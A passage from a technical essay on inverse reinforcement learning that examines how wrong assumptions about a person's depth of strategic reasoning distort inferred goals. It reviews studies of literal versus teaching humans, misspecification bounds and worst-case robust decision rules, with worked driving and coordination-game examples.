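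The algorithm's estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the doctors share a goal. A doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may give more weight to the short term, or may worry more about the complications of prolonged ventilation. If the doctors' goals differ, the algorithm will still attribute the difference in their decisions to patience.

### Watching people plan

Researchers can also measure planning depth in tasks where they already know the rewards. Felso et al. (2022) used a task in which people click to reveal future rewards before choosing a route. The clicks provide evidence about planning that the final choice does not, as opened boxes did in the bargaining experiments.

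Bayesian IRL can also be applied to planning itself, to infer how much effort thinking takes for each person. It estimates mental effort in general separately from the effort of looking further ahead. As in Alaoui and Penta's theory of strategic depth, a person who finds thinking more effortful stops early but may look further ahead when more is at stake.

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, tested whether the method could detect differences between people in an experiment that varied the cost of planning. The method reliably recovered the depth cost for around 70% of participants. The inferred costs didn't predict questionnaire answers, including those about planning, although there were some smaller correlations. This result isn't decisive, because people may overrate their own planning, but it leaves open whether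 a cost measured in a clicking task applies to the same person in traffic.

A direct test of joint estimation would need real people with known goals. The simulated players' goals were known, but these players followed the model that the algorithm assumed, or one very like it. The traffic recordings showed real drivers, whose goals were unknown. An experimenter could pay people to pursue a particular goal, hide that goal from the algorithm, and then compare it with the algorithm's estimate. Like the guessing games, this would rely on people wanting the money.

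Kim and colleagues' pedestrian game is close to a suitable test, since it has a published score that rewards quick crossings and penalises collisions. However, their current method would have an unfair advantage because its planners already receive part of that score during training, including a penalty for being hit by a car.

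## How much error a wrong depth assumption causes

Main-lane drivers in the merges that Tian and colleagues studied looked cautious or keen to get ahead, depending on how the observer assumed they reasoned. Nobody knows those drivers' true goals, so the size of the error is unknown, but we can calculate it for simpler choices.

### From a wrong belief to a wrong goal

Suppose a person can go to a café, hoping to meet a friend, or stay at home. Going is worth β more than staying if the friend comes, and the two are equally good if the friend doesn't. In the equation S = α + β·B, α is then zero, so the log odds of going are β·B, where B is the probability the person gives to the friend coming. An observer who assumes a different probability, B̂, infers the stake

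β̂ = S / B̂ = β · (B / B̂).

The inferred stake is the true stake times the true belief divided by the assumed belief. Suppose the person goes 71% of the time, so S is 0.9. If they reason one step and think the friend decides at random, B is 0.5. If they reason further and expect the friend to want to meet too, B might be 0.9.

| Person's belief | Belief the observer assumes | True stake | Inferred stake | Error |
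| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 44% too low |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80% too high |

The error grows quickly when the assumed belief is close to zero. An observer who assumes 0.05 when the person believes 0.5 estimates a stake ten times too large. More observations don't help, because the ratio doesn't depend on how many there are.

The observer at least gets the sign right here. In the meet-or-avoid game, where one choice could fit opposite goals, the sign can be wrong too. Let m be the value of meeting the opponent (negative for someone who wants to avoid them) and p the probability the person gives to the opponent going Right. The advantage of going Right is m·(2p − 1), so an observer who assumes p̂ infers

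m̂ = m · (2p − 1) / (2p̂ − 1).

The inferred goal has the wrong sign whenever the person's belief p and the assumed belief p̂ are on opposite sides of 50%. Assuming 0.55 when the person believes 0.45 reverses the inferred goal, while assuming 1.0 when the person believes 0.6 only makes the goal look a fifth as strong as it is.

The sign can also flip when the unknown goal is α instead of β. If the observer of the merge knows that a near miss costs 4, the inferred cost of delay is the true cost plus 4·(p̂ − p), where p is now the probability that the ramp car comes in. Suppose a patient driver's true cost is 1. If the driver reasons two steps (p = 0) and the observer assumes one (p̂ = 1), the inferred cost is 5, higher than the hurried driver's 3. If the driver reasons one step and the observer assumes two, the inferred cost is −3, as if the driver enjoyed delays. An observer would probably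 suspect the model after getting −3, but a cost of 5 looks reasonable.

Wrong assumptions about what people know of each other's goals can have a similar effect. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes two cars that want the same lane, where each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. Both drive too cautiously and get stuck. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals may conclude that both want to stay where they are. In a simulation, an algorithm that made this assumption found the right target lane once the cars had got past the deadlock. An algorithm that also estimated the drivers' beliefs was no better at first, and explained the deadlock by the wrong beliefs.

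Errors in planning depth work the same way. If the person's discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ̂, the observer's estimate of a reward n steps away is (γ/γ̂)ⁿ times its true value. For a reward 20 steps away, assuming a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.99 makes the estimate 2.3 times the true value.

In a grid example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward. An observer who assumes noisy choice with no limit on planning depth concludes that a more distant reward can't be much larger, although the person never considered the distant one. Across random environments and a driving task, a person's bias harmed inference far more when the observer mistook it for noise than when the observer knew about it. The harm varies between tasks, though. Kim and colleagues inferred fairly similar rewards with and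 without a limit on planning depth.

### Taking a literal person for a teacher

In the cases so far, the person acts without considering the observer. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose actions that make their goal clear, and the robot may allow for this when it interprets those actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for the robot to overestimate or underestimate the person's strategic depth.

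In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person only wants to get there, and takes the grass and the pavement equally often if grass is allowed. A teaching person always takes the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the robot starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, then sees the person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, calculates a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A teaching-aware robot, which assumes a teaching person, is certain that it is forbidden. If the person was literal and the grass is allowed, the teaching-aware robot is certain but wrong. If the person was teaching, the literal robot is right but less confident than it could be.

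Milli and Dragan prove a general version. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. H₀ is the literal person and R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀. H₁ is a teaching person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one line for each inequality:

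1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

Lines 2 and 3 together mean that reading a teaching person literally is never worse than reading a literal person as a teacher.

The proof works for a person at any level k and a person at level k + 1, not only when H₀ is literal, so assuming one step too few is never worse than assuming one step too many. The proof doesn't extend to errors of two steps, because a person at level 2 chooses actions that suit a teaching-aware robot, and those actions could confuse a literal robot.

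The theorem allows the person to be quite irrational, as long as each level does no worse than the one below when paired with the same robot. The robot, however, must respond optimally to the person it assumes, and both must have the same payoff. Two merging drivers who each want to go first don't have the same payoff, so the theorem doesn't show which depth is safer for a self-driving car to assume for the driver beside it.

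The theorem also compares pairs that differ in the person as well as the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case where this matters. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are left, and the person goes first. For shape A, the person's block has to go at the side. For shape B, one block goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

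A literal person who wants A therefore always chooses the side, and one who wants B chooses it half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises it to at most

2b / (1 + b),

however reliably it assumes people choose. With b = 1/4, this is 0.4. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and finishes B. If the person puts their block on top, the robot also finishes B. Someone who wants A can't get it, whatever they do. This happens whenever b is below 1/3.

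A teaching-aware robot takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. If people want A a quarter of the time and make no random errors, the robots build the right shape this often:

| | Teaching person | Literal person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Teaching-aware robot | 100% | 62.5% |

The table matches Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the literal robot has the better worst case, as their theorem guarantees. But using the literal robot with a teaching person lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, while using the teaching-aware robot with a literal person lowers it by only 12.5. If both kinds of people are equally common, the teaching-aware robot is right 81% of the time and the literal robot 75%.

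Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that teaching-aware robots give people more control even when the robot's model of them is wrong. In this example, that is true for everyone who wants A, but a literal person who wants B has less control than before because they unintentionally signal A half the time.

### When people tried to teach

Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on recordings of real people from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved around a small grid towards a goal worth 10 points, with each point worth 2 cents. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions.

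One group only did the task. The other group heard that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own. The people trying to teach took detours through several safe colours, and sometimes went back and forth between them. Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm, which interprets people literally, learned more from the teaching group than from the other group.

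Milli and Dragan had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions each person had. As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the teaching-aware robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The theorem predicts that the teaching-aware robot will do at least as well as the literal one in this case, and in simulations with ideal teachers it did better.

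People who try to teach don't always act as the model of a teacher predicts. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those just doing the task. In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people told to show where a reward was took the more revealing route only about 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people who were just collecting it.

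Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest were literal. The teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot's accuracy also fell to 90% when each simulated person mixed teaching and literal actions in the proportion that best fitted one of the real people. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the teaching-aware robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways that reduce the teaching-aware robot's accuracy more.

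The participants thought they were teaching another person and might teach a machine differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this model of teaching is fragile, but weaker evidence that robots should always interpret people literally.

Language models can also infer too much from what people do. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions that left out details. When the speaker expected listeners to fill in the missing details from context, the models filled them in 89% to 98% of the time. With a literal speaker, they still did this 70% to 92% of the time, even when feedback suggested that it was probably a mistake. Claude filled in the details 92.4% of the time with each speaker.

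### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate model of how people teach does not necessarily help a robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan found that a half-and-half mixture of the teaching and literal models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but using this mixture did not improve the teaching-aware robot's guesses about people's goals.

They show with a small example that better predictions can even make inference worse. With drivers in place of their abstract labels, suppose an observer has nine recordings of drivers whose goals are known, and tests two models on them:

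| | Brakes | Coasts | Holds speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings of patient drivers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recordings of hurried drivers | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, patient driver | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exact model, hurried driver | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Distorted model, hurried driver | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The exact model matches how often each kind of driver took each action. It gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶·(1/3)³, which is four times the distorted model's (2/3)⁴·(1/3)⁵.

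Suppose the observer uses each model to infer the drivers' goals from their actions, and starts by treating the two goals as equally likely. Both models correctly identify every driver who brakes or holds speed, so only the three who coast matter. The exact model gives each of them a 1/2 chance of being hurried, so the joint probability of their true goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125. The distorted model gives each a 2/3 chance of being hurried. Two of them are, so the joint probability is (1/3)·(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse their conclusion, but it should be 2.) The observer therefore infers the goals better with the distorted model, even though it predicts the drivers' actions less accurately.

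The distorted model does better here because its error offsets the observer's mistaken assumption that hurried and patient drivers are equally common. The recordings contain twice as many hurried drivers as patient ones. With the right proportions, the exact model scores 0.148 and the distorted one 0.128. But an observer rarely has an exact model, and the better predictor of two imperfect models won't necessarily be better at inferring goals. Prediction depends on how likely each action is, while inference depends only on how much more likely the action is under one goal than another.

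### Small errors in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person is good enough. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like but whose inferred reward is very far from the true one. The proof constructs someone who is unusually drawn to exactly the actions the observer happened to see. For example, a driver might be unusually fond of driving at exactly 61.37 mph. This hardly changes the overall distribution of speeds, but an observer who sees 61.37 and doesn't know about the habit will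 take it as evidence about the driver's goals. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

This requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward, and c measures how strongly log-concave it is. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

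Strategic reasoning can break this condition. In the meet-or-avoid game, a level-3 person goes Left if they strongly want either to avoid or to meet the opponent, and goes either way if they don't care. As the value of meeting rises, Left becomes less attractive and then more attractive, so the bound doesn't apply. Even when the condition holds, the bound is weak if people choose very predictably. For a single noisy choice between two actions whose probabilities can range from 5% to 95%, 2/c is about 42.

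Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 500, which is too high to be useful.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the errors were much smaller. On three grids with simulated short-sighted people, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers also had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game and trained a model to imitate them. The people often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the researchers gradually moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation model, the estimate of where the person wanted to land steadily improved.

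These are easy tests, with only one unknown number to infer. The observer's model also moved in a straight line towards the right answer, but a researcher improving a model in practice doesn't know the right answer. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that better models of people lead to better inferences may usually be true, but their bound only limits how large the error can be. The actual error can rise while the bound falls, as in Milli and Dragan's example.

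In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistakes an observer can make and still be sure of inferring the right preferences. An observer who assumes noisy choice can be wrong about how noisy the person is and still correctly rank every way of behaving. If the observer only needs to know the best way to behave, the person just has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the observer assumes perfect choice, any mistake removes the guarantee. Under either assumption, a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to also removes it.

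An observer who assumes the wrong depth of reasoning can have the wrong model of what a driver thinks each action leads to. For a single driver, the other cars are part of the environment. A driver who reasons one step expects the ramp car to press on regardless, so an observer makes this mistake by assuming that the driver predicts the ramp car correctly. A wrong assumption about planning depth works much like a wrong discount factor.

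*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that mistakes about noise are harmless because they rescale every reward equally. But in the merge, a wrong depth assumption rescales only the penalty for a near miss, which changes its size relative to the penalty for delay.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct preferences. In 2022, they had presumed that the one would lead to the other. They measure the error as a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if both functions rank every way of behaving identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who is even slightly wrong about either the discount factor or what actions lead to can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

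A small mistake about the discount factor can cause a large error when large costs and benefits nearly cancel out. Suppose a toll road takes a deposit of $1,000 and refunds $1,015 one step later. To a driver with a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 1,015 × 0.99 − 1,000 = $4.85. An observer who assumes 0.98 calculates a loss of $5.30. If the driver otherwise has no preference between roads, the observer will conclude that driving on the toll road is worth $10.15 to the driver. With a deposit of $10 and a refund of $10.15, the same mistake would cause an error of about 10 cents.

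Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid these cases, but the observer must be careful not to rule out the true one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when two people want opposite things, if neither wants them much. Skalse and Abate's own measure ignores how strongly people feel, so it counts confusing a very slight preference with its opposite as the largest possible error, though the mistake would hardly matter to the person.

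The two groups' results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible goals, while Hong and colleagues consider the average over possible observations of one person, under conditions that exclude the worst cases. Both mostly concern small mistakes, but a mistake about strategic depth is often large. For example, a patient main-road driver brakes with probability 0.95 at level 1 and 0.27 at level 2. A level-k model has no levels in between, so an observer who is off by one level can be badly wrong about how the driver chooses.

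## Acting well when depth stays uncertain

An observer who can't tell how deeply a person reasons can look for a robust action instead of assuming one depth. A robust action is one that turns out acceptably under every combination of goal and depth consistent with the data. Sometimes no such action exists, or the only one is to do very little.

### Averaging over depth

In the meet-or-avoid game, the person goes Left against an opponent who wants to avoid them. An observer who assumes one step of reasoning is certain that this person wants to avoid the opponent. Suppose another observer starts with equal odds on the two goals and gives levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whatever the goal. This observer knows that level-0 players go Right. A person who wants to avoid goes Left at levels 1 and 3, so with probability 0.7. A person who wants to meet goes Left at levels 2 and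 3, so with probability 0.5. Therefore

P(avoid | Left) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

The same person then goes Right against an opponent who wants to meet them. Left then Right fits a person who wants to meet at level 2 or 3, and a person who wants to avoid only at level 3:

P(meet | Left, Right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71.

The second observer has changed their mind, but was never very sure. The first was certain, and has now seen a pair of choices that a level-1 person would make only by mistake.

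The 71% assumes that the person reasons at the same level both times. If the level is drawn separately for each opponent, the figure is 78%, because someone who wants to avoid would go Left with probability 0.7 and then Right with probability only 0.2. The truth is probably in between. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, had 72 students play guessing games and versions of the 11–20 game. Students' choices in the two kinds of game were uncorrelated. Research assistants also judged the students' levels from written messages, and those levels had a correlation of about 0.26, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

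The result also depends on the probabilities given to the levels, and experiments can supply these. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games provide one set. Wang and colleagues quote two more for the 11–20 game, from Arad and Rubinstein and from Goeree, Louis and Zhang. Here are all three, rescaled to cover only levels 1 to 3:

| Source of the probabilities | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | "Avoid" after Left | "Meet" after Left, Right |
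| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed above | 50%, 30%, 20% | 58% | 71% |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford | 65%, 31%, 4% | 67% | 90% |
| Arad and Rubinstein | 16%, 41%, 43% | 42% | 66% |
| Goeree, Louis and Zhang | 35%, 51%, 14% | 43% | 82% |

After one choice, which goal is more likely depends only on whether level 1 is more common than level 2, and experiments have given conflicting results on that. After two choices, "meet" is more likely whichever level probabilities the observer uses, because at every level where someone who wants to avoid would choose Left then Right, someone who wants to meet would too.

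A wrong anchor does more damage. If there is a 30% chance that level-0 players go Left instead of Right, the 71% falls to 60%, and at a 50% chance the two choices give no information about the goal. This much doubt is realistic. In one version of the 11–20 game, the numbers are in a row of boxes, from 19 down to 11 and then 20 at the right-hand end, and the bonus goes to whoever picks the box just left of the other player's. If level-0 players pick 20, then level 1 picks 11, level 2 picks 12, and only level 9 picks 19. Yet 19 is one of the two most popular choices, which casts doubt on the assumption that level-0 players pick 20.

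Wang and colleagues found that students whose messages showed no strategic reasoning picked 20 only 39% of the time. The best response to what those students actually did is 19, so 19 is level 1 when their behavior is the anchor and level 9 from the other anchor. The choice may not reflect depth at all, since 34 of the 47 students who suggested 19 or 20 mentioned wanting a safe payoff, which is a goal rather than a level of reasoning.

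### Preparing for the worst case

Suppose a machine can bring the person and the opponent together, keep them apart, or leave them alone. Its loss is how much worse off the person ends up than under the best of the three:

| Action | Person wants to meet | Person wants to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring together | 0 | 10 |
| Keep apart | 10 | 0 |
| Leave alone | 4 | 4 |

With the original probabilities, the average loss after the first choice is 4.2 for keeping the person and the opponent apart and 4 for leaving them alone, so averaging already favours leaving them alone. After the second choice, bringing them together becomes the better option on average, with a loss of 2.9. There is still a 29% chance that the person wants to avoid the opponent, in which case bringing them together results in a loss of 10, so this option is not robust if such a loss is unacceptable.

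Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing by the worst case. The machine keeps the whole set 𝓡 of reward functions that fit the data and picks the action x that solves

min over x of (max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x)),

where L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. Here that means leaving the two alone, for a loss of 4 either way. If even 4 is too much, no robust action exists, and the machine needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

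In their illustration, a learner has six pieces of evidence about which objects Alice likes to pass on a road, and must estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Estimates compatible with this evidence range from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary compatible estimate could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39. But the range includes zero, so the learner still can't be sure which way Alice prefers to steer.

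The same calculation works for the merge. If an observer of the three ramps knows that the penalty for a near miss is 4, they can infer that the drivers' penalty for delay is between 1 and 3. An estimate of 2 is then off by at most 1, although it matches neither the patient driver nor the hurried one.

Caution raises the average loss when the worst case is unlikely. In the table of losses, the average loss from leaving the two alone is 1.1 higher than from bringing them together. Suppose only 1% of people reason at level 3 and 30% at level 2. The chance that the person wants to avoid is then about 3%, but the worst-case rule still means leaving the two alone, with an average loss of 3.7. The rule doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. One could drop the least likely explanations first, but that requires the probabilities that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

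The rule also needs a limit on how strongly people can want things. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers show that without this limit, every way of behaving can have an unlimited worst-case loss, so the rule can't choose between them. They suggest acting on the average of the compatible rewards instead. This brings back a prior, because the average gives every compatible reward equal weight.

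### Limiting the cost of mistakes

An observer may not know how a person reasons but have some idea how much their mistakes could cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build the set of compatible rewards this way. For each person they watch, they state a limit ε and keep only the rewards under which

(best possible result) − (this person's result) ≤ ε.

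They then keep only the rewards that pass the test for every person observed. Observing more people can only shrink this set, and the true reward stays in it as long as every limit is correct.

This method needs no level or anchor, but someone has to choose ε, the largest mistake the observer allows for. Suppose a driver brakes at a ramp where cars actually come in 25% of the time, and a near miss carries a penalty of 4. Holding speed would have carried an average penalty of 1, so braking was a mistake if the driver's penalty for delay is higher than that. With ε = 0.5, the observer concludes that the delay penalty is at most 1.5. But the hurried one-step driver, whose delay penalty is 3, also brakes here. That driver's mistake is 2, so the observer has ruled out the correct penalty, which an ε of 2 would have kept. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when nobody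 knows the right ones, and tightening them gradually while checking how well the result performs.

The method was tested on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, using simulated people who each knew just one. Error was measured as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method, which treats frequent behaviour as desirable, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Nobody in the data was close to optimal, but they made their mistakes in different places. Twenty drivers who all reason one step would probably add much less, because they would all make the same mistake.

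A reward function that values everything equally fits the observations no matter how many people the observer watches. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that remain, the one that best separates the behavior of the people they watched from a policy known to be worse. This is a reasonable normative assumption.

Sometimes it is enough to know what someone won't do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask when an observer can rule out an action in a new situation. They study AI systems that pursue a known goal as well as their beliefs allow, when the observer doesn't know all of those beliefs.

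In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. In the existing records, 40% of patients already had that value. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage across all patients. The observer doesn't know what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

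This range assumes that the AI correctly predicts the results of each treatment on its existing patients. If its probabilities could be wrong by up to 0.1, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. When people with limited strategic depth predict one another, their probabilities can be wrong by much more than 0.1. Watching the AI in more situations narrows the range, but an observer who knows that something about the patients has changed, but not how, can never rule out any action.

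### Getting better evidence

An observer who can choose what to watch should look for a situation in which different goals lead to different acts at every likely depth. With the original probabilities for levels 1 to 3, watching a single choice in the meet-or-avoid game would reveal the goal this often:

| The person faces | Chance of guessing the goal correctly |
| --- | --- |
| An opponent who wants to avoid | 60% |
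| An opponent who wants to meet | 90% |
| A machine that they know goes Right | 100% |

Watching the person face both opponents also gives 90%, so the choice of situation matters more here than the number of observations. To learn the depth as well, the observer needs at least three choices, because two goals and three levels make six combinations, and two choices between Left and Right can produce only four different records. Zhang and Sarkar design games in which every level acts differently, but they fix the payoffs, which are unknown here.

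All of these designs except the machine depend on the anchor. If level-0 players really go Left, an observer relying on the opponent who wants to meet will guess the goal correctly only 10% of the time. The machine helps only if people care about meeting it.

The observer could also ask the person what they expect the opponent to do. If the person goes Left and says the opponent will probably go Left, they want to meet, whatever their level or the anchor. In Gill and Rosokha's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, about half of the students initially chose a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 95% of the maximum given their stated beliefs, and about a quarter chose the best one. The other half followed their beliefs less closely. Asking before the person chooses can also change the choice.

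Wang and colleagues infer beliefs less directly, from messages between teammates, as Burchardi and Penczynski did. Each student writes a message to persuade a teammate before seeing the teammate's suggestion. Teammates share their earnings, so they have a reason to explain themselves well. But a persuasive argument may not be the one that led to the choice, and many messages omit the belief about level-0 players from which the reasoning starts. In the game with the row of boxes, the research assistants could identify that belief for only 21 of the 72 students.

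An observer can avoid the problem of strategic depth by studying choices that involve nobody else. When a driver alone on the road pays a toll to save five minutes, the observer learns something about how much the driver values time, because the driver has no ramp car to predict. The observer can still misjudge that value if the time is saved later in the journey, since the driver may not plan that far ahead. The driver may also have goals that only appear around other people, such as not wanting to be overtaken. Similarly, people overbid less in a lottery than in the equivalent auction.

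All of these methods can fail if people behave differently because someone is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of money in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both sides with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, these participants were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

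A machine trained on these choices would overestimate how much people insist on fairness when nobody is learning from them. Assuming that people choose in order to teach might correct for this, although taking their choices literally is the safer default when the person and the machine share a goal. But the change in people's choices persisted after the training ended, which teaching alone doesn't explain. The training may have changed what people wanted, or just left them with a habit.

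### People who are still learning

Depth can also change while the observer watches. Suppose someone who wants to avoid the opponent plays the original game twenty times, reasoning one step in the first ten games and two steps in the rest. They go Left ten times and then Right ten times. An observer who pools the choices will conclude that the person has no preference.

An observer can sometimes infer a person's goal from the order of their choices. If the goal stays the same and depth only rises, never beyond level 3, a switch from Left to Right means the person wants to avoid and has moved from level 1 to level 2. A switch from Right to Left is ambiguous, because the person may want to meet and have moved up from level 1, or want to avoid and have moved from level 2 to level 3.

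Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from a person who learns by trying things and seeing the results. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. If that person's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always bets on the person's last action has a total loss of at most

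1 + f(T).

In the proof, the observer repeats each of the person's choices one step later, and so makes the same mistakes, plus perhaps one bad guess at the start. The observer doesn't need a theory of how the person thinks.

But this reveals only the best action. Someone who orders soup every day may dislike everything else on the menu, or may like all of it equally. Both are consistent with a no-regret learner, and no amount of watching will show which is true. A machine could safely order soup for this person, but it would have no basis for choosing a substitute if the soup ran out.

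The second kind of learner makes noisy choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards. Such a person keeps choosing worse options sometimes, and how often they do so shows how much worse those options are. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to action a, the observer estimates its reward as

R(a) = (1/β)·(ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions),

up to an added constant, where β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. It shrinks more slowly when some actions are rare, and the observer has to know β.

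Both results assume that the person eventually learns what is best for them. In the first game of Gill and Rosokha's experiment, 187 of the 394 students were in groups whose beliefs were close to an even spread over all ten strategies. By the last game the number had fallen to 113, so many people still held roughly level-1 beliefs after 24 games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that their noisy learner doesn't capture human limits of this kind.

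The results also assume that an action's value stays the same, which fails when the other players are learning too. A person who wants to meet their opponent may learn that the opponent usually goes Left, and start going Left too. The opponent, who wants to avoid the person, then has a reason to switch to Right. That switch would lower the value of going Left, so an observer who relies on the person's last action may be relying on one that no longer serves the person's goal.

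### Choosing an approach

| Approach | What the observer needs to know | When it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over depths | The anchor, and how common each goal and depth is | The anchor is wrong, or depth depends on the goal in a way the observer hasn't allowed for |
| Choose for the worst case | Which goals are possible, and a limit on their strength | An unlikely goal dictates the action, or every action is unacceptable under some goal |
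| Limit the cost of mistakes | The most each person could be losing, and the real results of each action | The limit is too tight, or everyone makes the same mistake |
| Choose informative situations | How each goal and depth would act | The anchor is wrong, or people want something different in the new situation |
| Ask for beliefs | That people report the beliefs they act on | The question changes the choice, or people act on something else |
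| Watch choices made alone | That the same goal applies without company | The goal concerns other people, or planning depth is short |
| Follow a learner | That the person learns what is best | Learning stops early, or other people adapt |

An observer can combine several of these approaches, and the right mixture depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a self-driving car misjudges how much a driver minds waiting, it may lose a few seconds or annoy somebody, so averaging is good enough for deciding when to offer a gap. But when deciding how close to drive, the car should allow for every kind of driver it can't rule out, including one who reasons two steps and expects the car to give way.
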